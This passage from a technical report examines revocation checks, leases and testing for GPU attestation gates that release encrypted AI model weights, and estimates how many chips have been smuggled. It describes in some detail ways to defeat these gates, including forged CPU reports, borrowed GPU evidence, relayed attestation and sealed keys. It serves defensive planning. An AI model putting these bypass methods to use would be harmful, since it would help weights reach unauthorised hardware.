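| Stored status | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 25 hours 5 minutes |
| Live status with a matching nonce | About zero | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Live status with a long token | About zero | 8 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Live status with a long lease | About zero | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |
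| No re-attestation | Any | Any | None | No limit until the VM stops |

The 24-hour status comes from Nvidia's September 2024 sample response, which is for a certificate other than a GPU's own. The five-minute token comes from Intel's sample, and the eight-hour token comes from Kostal and colleagues' sample. The lease lengths are assumptions. An owner should replace all these numbers with its own system's values.

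The calculation starts when the OCSP service begins to return "revoked", so it excludes the time Nvidia takes to learn of a diversion, investigate it and publish the revocation. For a smuggled chip, that could take weeks or months, so shortening the lease from a day to an hour would make little difference to the total delay.

A short lease also does little if someone has extracted the chip's private key. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. Someone could copy them over a 10-gigabit network connection in about two minutes, long before the lease ended. Leases therefore mainly help with diverted chips whose keys are intact.

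### Why the OCSP nonce matters for stored answers

The largest part of the 25 hours comes from the stored status, which a verifier can use only if its developer has turned off the OCSP nonce check. The verifier then accepts any correctly signed response that is still within its validity period, including a "good" response issued before the revocation. Nvidia recommends using HTTPS in this case, which makes it harder for an attacker to insert an old response but doesn't stop the verifier from using one it has stored itself.

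The sample Rego policy for the eight-GPU server tests for a "good" status but not for a fresh one. One more line inside the test of each GPU would add this:

```rego
chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches"] == true
```

The line would reject every answer from a store such as Trust Outpost, so it does not suit an isolated data centre. The equivalent field is optional in the draft by Kostal and colleagues, and the sample result omits it, so an owner should confirm that its verifier supplies the field before requiring it.

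An owner that accepts stored OCSP responses needs to know how old they are. Each response includes the time it was signed, but Nvidia's version 3 claims have no field for it, so the owner would need a local verifier that reads the time from the response.

Reference values can go stale too. According to an IETF wiki page, responses from Nvidia's reference-value service include no caching instructions, so each client decides how long to keep them.

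### Intel's remedy for stale verification data

Intel had a similar problem with the data for checking its CPUs. A verifier compares a CPU's report with Intel's information on the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software on which the machine's security depends. This TCB information lists security updates and identifies insecure versions. Intel publishes an "early" and a "standard" edition of it, and both are valid at the same time. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's support forum, the standard edition is the default and comes out 12 months after the early one.

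A verifier could therefore approve a CPU against data a year out of date. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) explains that a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not distinguish between the valid editions of the data. The problem had been minor when those editions were at most six weeks apart. Beekman works for Fortanix, which raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

Intel's remedy is the TCB evaluation data number, which rises by one each time Intel publishes new data after a security fix. Intel also provides a signed list of the latest numbers. A verifier can compare the number in its data with the list, or request the data for a particular number. The model owner can make the same comparison for a finished result, because Intel's sample token includes the number (21 in the sample).

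Using the newest data makes many sound machines count as out of date after each fix. Intel's *Platform TCB* explains that Intel Trust Authority applies new data immediately, while cloud providers need time to update all their machines. One of Intel's sample policies accepts out-of-date machines for seven months. The newest data can also be wrong. In Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel admitted that the early edition of its data had required a stricter update than some machines needed.

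These numbers apply only to the CPU and do not make a GPU's revocation status fresher. A relying party can use them to set a minimum version for the data used to produce a result, but it cannot use Nvidia's GPU claims to set a similar minimum for stored OCSP answers.

### Short leases and outages

Without leases, an outage at Nvidia's OCSP service affects only servers that need a key, mostly those starting up. With leases, it can also stop models that are already running. If a server has a one-hour lease and renews it every 30 minutes, an outage of little more than half an hour could stop its model.

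Renewals also depend on several services running at once. If the verifier is Intel Trust Authority, these are Intel Trust Authority itself, NRAS, the OCSP service and the key-release service. The first general release of Nvidia's reference architecture leaves the operator to set up backup copies of Trustee, whereas C8s runs two copies of its certificate service. Frequent renewals also add load. A customer with 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers would make 3,000 renewal requests a day if each server renewed hourly and 36,000 if each renewed every five minutes. Nvidia may limit the rate of requests.

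A longer lease with frequent renewals avoids much of this trade-off. If a server has a 24-hour lease and renews it every hour, it can keep running through an outage of at least 23 hours. The serving program can also stop as soon as it receives a "revoked" answer, so an honest customer's compromised chip would normally stop within about an hour. A hostile customer could block that answer, but only keep the chip running until the lease expired.

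The owner can also prevent the three periods from adding up by making every lease end 24 hours after the OCSP service signed the status it relies on. A revoked chip could then run for at most 24 hours after the revocation, whether the verifier used a live status or a stored one. During an outage, a server that restarted with a status signed 20 hours earlier would get a four-hour lease.

When a lease runs out, the program should stop answering at once but could wait an hour before erasing the weights. If the lease ran out because of an outage that ends within that hour, a healthy server can resume without reloading the model. For most owners, a one-day lease renewed hourly is a sensible starting point, because an extra day of use on a diverted chip harms them less than frequent interruptions for every honest customer.

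## Testing the checkpoint and knowing what it cannot prove

When no GPU has been revoked, a checkpoint that ignores revocation behaves exactly like one that checks for it. The model owner can tell which kind it has only by submitting attestation evidence that should be rejected.

Nvidia's reference architecture has a template for recording such tests. In the positive test, a workload attests, the key-release service gives it a test key, and the model answers requests. The negative tests use a modified VM image, a GPU with confidential mode off, expired verification data, the wrong Kubernetes runtime setting, and an attempt to run a command inside the protected workload. All five must fail closed. The template has no test for a revoked certificate, an unlisted GPU or an old nonce, so a system could pass every test without checking revocation.

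The template assigns the tests to the server's manufacturer or integrator and to solution architects. The model owner should repeat the negative tests itself, using a test key and dummy weights so that a mistaken release does no harm.

### Evidence the checkpoint should refuse

The following tests combine some of Nvidia's with others that a revocation checkpoint needs:

| Test | How to set it up | What the log should show |
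|---|---|---|
| Old nonce | Resubmit evidence from an earlier request | The expected and received nonces |
| Altered VM image | Change one file in the image and start it | The measurement that differs |
| Unapproved GPU firmware | Remove that version's reference values from a test verifier | The GPU and its firmware version |
| Debugging enabled | Start the VM in debug mode; separately, put a GPU in developer mode | Which component allows debugging |
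| Another VM's token | Present a valid token that belongs to a different VM | A mismatch between the token and the requester |
| Unlisted GPU | Take one of the eight identifiers off the admission list | The missing identifier, with a "good" status |
| Revoked certificate | Use one of the methods in the next part | The identifier, the "revoked" status and any reason |
| No revocation status | Block the verifier's connection to the OCSP service | "Status unavailable", not "revoked" |
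| Key-release service unreachable | Block the connection and restart the server | A failed key request in the server's own log |

A tester cannot easily alter the real firmware because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its main control firmware before running it. The firmware test instead removes the reference values, which also leaves the verifier with a measurement it cannot match.

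The test with another VM's token comes from a warning in CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the study of H100s and Intel TDX on Google Cloud. A relying party that uses Intel Trust Authority has to compare the token with the CPU's original report, or it is trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug that showed the danger exists in practice, and reported the bug to Intel.

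The last test in the table detects a saved key. CENSUS compares two ways of encrypting a VM's disk. The VM can fetch the key from a key-release service, or generate a key and seal it inside itself. A sealed key works without a network connection, but nobody outside the VM can revoke it. If the serving program sealed the model key this way, it could load the model after every restart without returning to the checkpoint.

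Each negative test should change one thing in a set-up that has just passed, because a service can refuse a request for a reason other than the one being tested. For example, if a tester edits a token to contain the word "revoked", the service refuses it because the edit has broken its signature, and the revocation rule never runs. The log has to record the reason for the refusal, and the tester has to read it.

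The model owner should confirm during the tests that its own copy of the logs arrives and names the GPU.

The owner should also repeat the tests after updates. When CENSUS installed version 565 of Nvidia's driver instead of the recommended 550, the VM crashed. For this reason, Nvidia's template includes tests of a software upgrade and a change of model key.

### Simulating a revoked GPU

Testers can test most of the checkpoint without a revoked GPU, which few of them have. The quickest method is to run the release policy on made-up claims. A tester copies the claims from a successful attestation, changes one GPU's status to "revoked" and confirms that the policy no longer matches. A second test should replace that GPU's claims with an error, because Nvidia's documentation leaves it unclear whether NRAS returns a revoked status or an error. These tests take seconds and can run whenever somebody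 edits the policy, but they don't cover the verifier or the connection to Nvidia.

A developer can include the verifier in a test by connecting a copy of it to a substitute for Nvidia's OCSP service. The verifier accepts only answers with a trusted signature, so the developer must change the service's address and also make the copy trust a test certificate authority. This copy must never reach production, where anyone with the test authority's key could make it accept a false status.

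Testers can try the checkpoint against a real revocation by installing a pre-release Nvidia driver on one server, because Nvidia keeps the reference values for these drivers on certificate hold. If the setting that permits holds is off, the checkpoint should refuse to release the key. This tests the whole path from Nvidia's responder to the key-release service, but the revoked certificate belongs to the driver, not the GPU.

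The most complete test would need Nvidia's help. A model owner with a support contract could ask Nvidia to put the certificate for one of the owner's GPUs on hold for a day. The owner would learn how NRAS reports a revoked GPU, how long the new status takes to arrive and whether Nvidia can restore the certificate. If Nvidia declines, the owner should record that nobody has tested the device certificate end to end.

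### What Nvidia excludes

A checkpoint can pass all these tests and still release a key to the wrong machine, because the tests assume that the evidence is genuine. Nvidia lists several threats that its architecture does not stop. Three of them matter most here:

- Physical attack on the hardware.
- Side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing or power use, from which an attacker can work out protected data.
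- A compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, who could delete the revocation rule or add a diverted chip to the admission list.

Nvidia also excludes flaws in the serving program, which could leak the weights even when the GPU is in good standing. The model owner can reduce the administrator risk by requiring two people to approve every policy change and sending the logs to a third person. The owner has much less control over physical attacks when the server is in someone else's building.

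The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe includes some physical attacks. An attacker may intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU or pull the GPU out of the server. The model excludes sophisticated attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which would probably destroy the chip. The CPU's memory is easier to reach because it sits in removable modules, and an attacker who breaks into the confidential VM through that memory does not need to tamper with the GPU.

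### Physical attacks on the CPU side

Researchers broke the CPU's protection repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. All four attacks below require physical access to a server and cheap equipment attached to its memory. The details come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026); and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The cost figure for DDRop comes from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. It matters here because TDX uses SGX programs to sign its attestation reports.

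| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, passed Nvidia attestation without protection and extracted signing keys from an AMD VM |
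| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Made protected VMs use old data and forged Intel TDX reports |

Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and argue that a hobbyist could now build it from second-hand parts. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected.

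TEE.fail is the most relevant to a GPU checkpoint. Members of the same team took keys from Intel machines that had every security update, so a release policy requiring the latest updates would not have refused them. They could use such a key to sign a report for a TDX machine that did not exist. They then attacked a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built on dstack, a tool for running software in TDX machines. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran with no protection.

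The team presented real evidence from a GPU in a different computer, so it did not have to break the GPU's own keys. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that Nvidia's report does not tie the GPU to a particular VM. The researchers wrote that they "don't even own a GPU to begin with".

### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD responded that these attacks fall outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel (2025) said of Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to register a vulnerability. An optional integrity check on newer Xeon processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed fourth- and fifth-generation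 Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

AMD announced no fixes for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), it listed updates for a flaw in its security processor that also required physical access to exploit. AMD could correct that flaw in firmware, whereas the memory attacks exploit the encryption hardware itself. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers a microcode fix for current CPUs impossible, and Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server.

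Nvidia told Goodin that it knew of the TEE.fail research, and that physical controls together with trust controls such as Intel TDX reduce the risk to GPUs. TEE.fail defeated TDX, so the mention of TDX offers little reassurance. Goodin also found Nvidia marketing that promised protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers". A model owner should rely on the exclusions in the technical documents rather than on the marketing.

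### Attacks through software

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change a protected VM's memory or forge valid AMD attestation reports. According to The Hacker News, the attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor and BIOS. A customer that runs the server on its own premises has that control. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers the remaining update in December. Once its customers can install the fixed version, the model owner can require it before releasing a key.

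That remedy fails for one older generation, AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which these processors derive their report-signing keys. An attacker with this secret can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including the newest. A version check cannot detect the forgery, so a cautious owner would refuse Milan processors altogether.

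### What forged evidence does to revocation

Suppose Nvidia has revoked all eight GPUs in a diverted server. The holder presents a forged CPU report together with evidence from eight good GPUs in another machine. Nvidia's OCSP service correctly returns "good" for those eight, and their firmware matches. The key-release service then sends the model key to an unprotected program, which decrypts the weights and loads them onto the revoked GPUs.

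Every check worked, but the GPUs that were checked never received the weights. The lease doesn't help either, because the program that received the key may not contain the owner's timer. The holder can also copy the decrypted weights to other servers, which won't need a key to run them. One successful forgery therefore ends the owner's control over that version of the model.

An admission list makes the forgery harder, because the borrowed evidence has to come from GPUs on the list. It would stop a stranger with eight ordinary H100s, but not the customer in the example, who could attest with its eight approved GPUs and run the model on another eight that Nvidia had revoked. The owner might detect this from its logs if the same identifiers appeared in two overlapping sessions, but not if the customer requested the key only once.

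The owner can also list approved CPUs. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says platform owners can identify their machines by certificate. Chuang and colleagues recommend giving secrets only to particular CPUs in physically secure places. Secret Network, a blockchain service that WireTap affected, limited itself to a curated list of known machines and stopped accepting new ones, according to Goodin. A verifier should also check Intel's own revocation lists, which CENSUS includes among the steps for verifying a CPU report. If Intel learned that somebody had stolen a CPU's key, it could revoke that CPU, as Nvidia can revoke a GPU.

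### Binding the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

Most systems connect the two kinds of evidence through software in the VM. CENSUS had to build this connection itself, because Intel's combined CPU and GPU attestation did not work on Google Cloud when it ran its tests in early 2025. Its method had two stages:

1. The server in the VM created a key and a certificate. The CPU's report included a hash of that certificate and the client's nonce, so the client knew that the certificate belonged to the attested VM.
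2. The client opened an encrypted connection with that certificate. Over it, the server checked that the GPU was in confidential mode, ready and not in developer mode, and returned the GPU's attestation result. Only then did the client upload its workload.

The GPU result can be trusted here only because the CPU report has already established which software collects it. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware the GPU runs but not the driver that loads it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU, so the CPU-side measurements have to cover the driver. Asad and colleagues follow the same order in C8s, where the CPU is the trust anchor and a combined report for the server includes the GPU's evidence.

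Combined reports therefore stop a customer from pairing an honest VM's report with a GPU result that some other program collected. But they all fail if an attacker can forge the CPU's report. Stronger binding would require the GPU to take part in the key release, for instance by decrypting the model key with a secret that never leaves the chip. Nvidia's architecture delivers the key to the VM instead.

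Researchers have also looked for ways to bind evidence to a connection or a place. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding it to a connection in attested TLS, which joins attestation to the encryption that websites use. None prevented an attacker from relaying the evidence, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. In a key-release service, that data would be the model key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a VM's evidence to one physical server chassis, because ordinary attestation shows what is running but not where.

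*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) identifies a GPU by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of full load on an RTX 5090, and a classifier distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. The paper also uses network delays to place a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A relay would have to imitate the enrolled GPU's timing pattern as well as its location.

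This might eventually add a check that doesn't depend on the CPU maker's keys. But the two cards in the identification test were different products, so the result doesn't establish that the method can tell one H100 from another. The paper relies on earlier work for that. Alpay and Alpay also say that their guarantee is not tamper-proof, and they intend it for cooperative hosts, which holders of revoked chips are unlikely to be.

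### The holder of a diverted chip owns the server

Chip makers can defend excluding physical attacks when a cloud provider runs the servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that these attacks require installing a device on the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better. A customer who rents a server there never touches it, and an employee who tampered with it would risk being caught.

When a chip has been diverted, the person the checkpoint is meant to refuse usually has the server in their own building, so they can attach equipment openly and take as long as they like. Nothing in the attestation result would alert the model owner to this. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats custody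 of the machine as separate from memory protection and attestation, and as needing its own proof.

The attack equipment costs under $1,000, far less than a single H100, so its price will not deter anyone who wants valuable weights. The skill required may deter some, because specialists developed these attacks and a buyer of smuggled chips would need someone able to reproduce them. The buyer would also need a suitable CPU and valid evidence borrowed from another GPU. The revocation check should work as intended on a company that doesn't know its server was diverted, since it has no reason to attempt an attack, and on one that wants the model but won't attack its own hardware.

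A model owner should therefore not rely on revocation to protect its most valuable weights on a customer's premises. It can keep those weights in data centres that it or a trusted provider guards, where physical attacks are hardest, though diverted chips are less likely to turn up there. For less valuable models, it can accept the risk at customer sites if it lists the approved CPUs and GPUs and has someone inspect the servers from time to time.

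## Which diverted chips would ever ask for a key

A key-release service can refuse only machines that request a key. Someone with a thousand diverted GPUs could run them for years without requesting one, and the GPUs would keep working even if Nvidia revoked all thousand certificates. The checkpoint's reach therefore depends on how the holders of diverted chips use them.

### Five uses and the keys they need

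| Use of the chip | What the work requires | Does it meet the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a closed model under licence | A key to the encrypted weights | Yes, if the model owner checks revocation |
| Processing another party's protected data | A key to the encrypted data | Yes, if the data's owner checks revocation |
| Running an open-weight model | Weights that anyone can download | No |
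| Training one's own model | The trainer's own data and code | No |
| Using a closed model over an API | An account with the model's developer | No; the model runs on other chips |

The eight-GPU server in the earlier example serves a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret. A key can also protect data. Suppose a bank rents GPUs from a small cloud company and releases the key to its records only to a machine that passes attestation. If the GPUs had been diverted and Nvidia had revoked them, they would fail attestation under the default settings of Nvidia's SDK, even if the bank had never thought about export controls. But many cloud customers rely on a contract instead of attestation, and the bank might pick a verifier that skips the revocation check.

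The holder of a revoked GPU can run an open-weight model without requesting a key, because the developer has published the weights. A company that trains its own model doesn't need a key either, because it already has its data and code. Nor does anyone who has obtained a decrypted copy of a closed model.

A customer's program uses an API to send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can close the account, but it never sees the customer's own GPUs, so it cannot check their certificates. A company could collect a closed model's answers this way and use them to train its own model on diverted chips.

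### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster Blackwell GPU counts as more than one. The median estimate of the number of actual chips is 466,000. On the median estimate, smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

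Epoch AI combined two calculations. One started from indictments and news investigations about chips that left the legitimate supply chain, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000.

Much of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, and the evidence does little to narrow that range. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower. Their rough agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is weaker support than agreement among independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

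Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

The documented cases range from a few dozen chips to tens of thousands:

| Case | Chips | Alleged or reported route |
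|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000, half of them B200s | A front company in Southeast Asia and a network of brokers |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 unaccounted for | Imports by a Singapore cloud company |
| Florida property company | 400 A100s | Thailand and Malaysia |
| Chinese universities and institutes | At least 56 | Suppliers without credentials, inside larger contracts |

Epoch AI derived the 80,000 figure from the $2.5 billion in server sales that prosecutors allege. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of those servers in China. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

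Prosecutors say the property company was a fake business in Tampa (Fortune, 2026). Law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found the university purchases by searching Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

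### What the holders do with the chips

Investigators have learned more about smuggling routes than about what the chips are used for. In December 2026, US prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They allege that the chips' buyers included Megaspeed and customers with ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. The new charges link Super Micro to Megaspeed, so Epoch AI's separate entries for the two may count some chips twice.

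Most of the buyers that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Fortune also mentions the suspected use of US-made technology in supercomputers that run nuclear-explosive and military simulations. A weapons laboratory would run its own programs on such a machine and not ask a foreign company for a key.

Commercial demand seems to come largely from companies that develop models. Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's records of $13.3 billion in contracts and linked the contracts to Chinese companies seeking computing power to develop frontier models (carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). But the records don't identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

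Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models. This suggests that the developers used Blackwell chips, but they weren't necessarily smuggled, because Chinese companies can also rent GPUs in overseas data centres. Megaspeed's records include a $1.52 billion order from an Alibaba subsidiary for 440 Blackwell systems under such a rental agreement.

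Epoch AI leaves rented overseas chips out of its estimate, though some may still count as diverted if the export licence barred the tenant from using them. Attestation would not reveal this, because it identifies the GPU but not the person sending it work. A tenant training its own model wouldn't need a key anyway.

None of these reports describes anyone using a diverted chip to run a closed model under licence. That is some evidence that such use is rare, but prosecutors have to prove an illegal export and have little reason to record what software the buyer ran.

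No one can directly measure the mix of work that diverted chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that software can recognise AI training from a server's power and network use with 95% accuracy. But researchers achieved this in data centres that cooperated, and the holder of a smuggled server is unlikely to provide such data.

### Open weights and the supply of closed ones

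In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed models. A company in China that fails the checkpoint can still run one of these open-weight models on the same GPUs. The gap would matter little for a customer-service chatbot but more for work that needs the strongest available model.

The checkpoint also depends on closed-model developers putting their weights on hardware they don't control, which few do. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that companies with on-premises requirements often have to build their own models or use open-source ones. Nvidia proposes key release as the solution. Its list of partners includes Red Hat, Intel, Fortanix and several server makers, but no developer of a leading closed model.

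Red Hat promotes a similar design. At a conference in June, Entenza (2026) presented "Private Model as a Service", in which a model with encrypted weights runs on a customer's H100 or B200 GPUs after a key-release service has checked the machine. He described the design as ready for production. The presentation shows that the software exists, but it doesn't show that developers of closed models have adopted it.

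Google is the clearest example of a developer that lets customers run closed models in their own data centres. In 2025 it announced that they could run Gemini there on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing, as part of a package called Google Distributed Cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models mainly through APIs and cloud providers, so the customer never holds the weights.

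A company with smuggled servers would be unlikely to buy Google's package, because it would have to sign a contract with a US company and might have to explain where its hardware came from. An unwitting buyer of diverted chips, such as a hospital that bought its servers from a dishonest reseller, is more likely to apply.

### Which GPUs can take part

A diverted chip can reach the checkpoint only if it supports attestation, which Nvidia introduced to its data-centre GPUs with Hopper. The A100s in the Florida case belong to the earlier Ampere generation, so a service that requires a GPU attestation report would refuse them whether or not Nvidia revoked anything.

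Most smuggled chips are newer than the A100. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper GPUs, and treats the rest as A100s. Its median estimate of 169,000 smuggled chips that year would include about 29,000 A100s. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between Hopper and Blackwell.

A chip that supports attestation may never use it. Confidential mode is optional, and Intel's C-language client can collect evidence only if the operator has already switched the mode on. Someone who trains a model on their own servers has no need to hide the data from themselves, so they can leave the mode off. The GPUs will work normally without ever presenting a certificate.

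Intel now supports multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the B200. Older papers sometimes describe confidential computing as limited to a single GPU, as early systems were. Under that limit, large models would never go through the checkpoint.

The current limits affect work that needs more than one server. Intel allows at most eight GPUs per request, so a model spread over four eight-GPU servers needs four requests, and the key-release service has to combine the results into one decision. According to Nvidia, confidential containers also don't protect network connections between applications, so the software on those servers has to encrypt its own traffic.

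### What a request reveals to Nvidia

A request for a key may expose a diverted chip before anyone has revoked it, because Nvidia collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity from each request to NRAS.

An attestation request could itself give Nvidia the lead it needs to revoke a diverted chip. Suppose Nvidia's records show that it sold an H100 for a data centre in Malaysia, but NRAS receives evidence from that GPU through an IP address in Shenzhen. Nvidia could ask the original buyer where the chip is. If the buyer had no good answer, Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate, and the chip would fail its next attestation.

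Nvidia's privacy notice does not list export enforcement among the reasons for collecting the data, and Nvidia promises in it to delete the data once it is no longer needed for the listed purposes. Those purposes include security, which Nvidia might interpret as covering stolen chips, but the notice doesn't commit the company to looking for them.

An IP address is also weak evidence of location, since the holder could route the request through another country or the model owner's server might forward it. The device identity is harder to disguise. If Nvidia already knows which GPUs disappeared from a shipment, a single request from one of them shows that somebody is using it.

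A smuggler who has read the notice has a reason never to send such a request. The chips detected this way will therefore tend to belong to careless holders and people who don't know their chips are diverted.

### Nvidia's fleet and location software

In December 2025, Nvidia also announced a service that monitors GPUs without waiting for a key request. Customers could choose whether to install the software. Nvidia said the software could not change how a GPU operates and that its GPUs contained no kill switches or tracking hardware.

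The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use and errors. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, it also collects attestation evidence and sends it to NRAS, daily or on demand, and the operator sees whether each GPU passed. Hopper GPUs get only the monitoring, although they support attestation for confidential computing.

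On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The requirement is meant to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The software then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips already smuggled.

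The announcement came in the same month as a US rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server seller with customers in Malaysia who would gladly install the software if it helped them get approval. A company that has already smuggled its chips does not have that incentive to install it.

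Public accounts of the location check give little detail. The check can indicate which country a GPU is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the server and the delay in the server's communications. Delay can set a maximum distance to the machine, because a round trip through optical fibre takes about one millisecond for every 100 kilometres between the two ends.

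The software would have to catch deceptions like the one in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors allege that smugglers showed US inspectors dummy servers after shipping the real ones to China. A dummy without a GPU cannot sign an attestation report, so a daily check on Blackwell chips would expose a simple fake. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, so a modified agent might send invented temperature and power readings for a Hopper server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, which lets customers inspect it but also helps anyone writing an imitation.

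A more capable smuggler could have the dummy pass each attestation request to the real GPU in China and return its signed report. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds. Nvidia could notice the delay only if it timed the GPU's signature and signing normally took a predictable time. If Nvidia timed only the reply from the server's software, it would locate the dummy instead of the GPU.

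A GPU that stops reporting is also a useful warning, though the operator may say it broke. Fleet Intelligence can give Nvidia a reason to investigate but cannot stop the chip. Nvidia mentions audits but not revocation when it describes the tool's role against smuggling.

### A worked example with 1,000 diverted GPUs

Nobody knows how much of the work on diverted chips needs a released key, so the 5% and 30% shares below are assumptions. Suppose 1,000 diverted GPUs all support attestation and are in 125 eight-GPU servers. Suppose also that each server does one kind of work, every key-release service checks revocation, and nobody forges evidence.

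| | 5% of work needs a key | 30% of work needs a key |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that request a key | 50 | 300 |
| GPUs that never request one | 950 | 700 |
| Refused if Nvidia has revoked all 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Refused if Nvidia has revoked a quarter, in whole servers | About 12 | 75 |
| Refused if Nvidia has revoked a quarter, scattered at random | About 45 | About 270 |

The one-quarter figure matches Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of diversion that is discovered. It is probably too high here, because Nvidia can't necessarily identify every chip in a smuggling scheme that has been discovered.

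The last row is much higher because one revoked GPU blocks its whole server. If Nvidia has revoked a quarter of the chips at random, the chance that all eight in a server are unrevoked is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%, so about 90% of servers fail. In practice Nvidia would more often identify complete servers or shipments, so the row above is the better guide.

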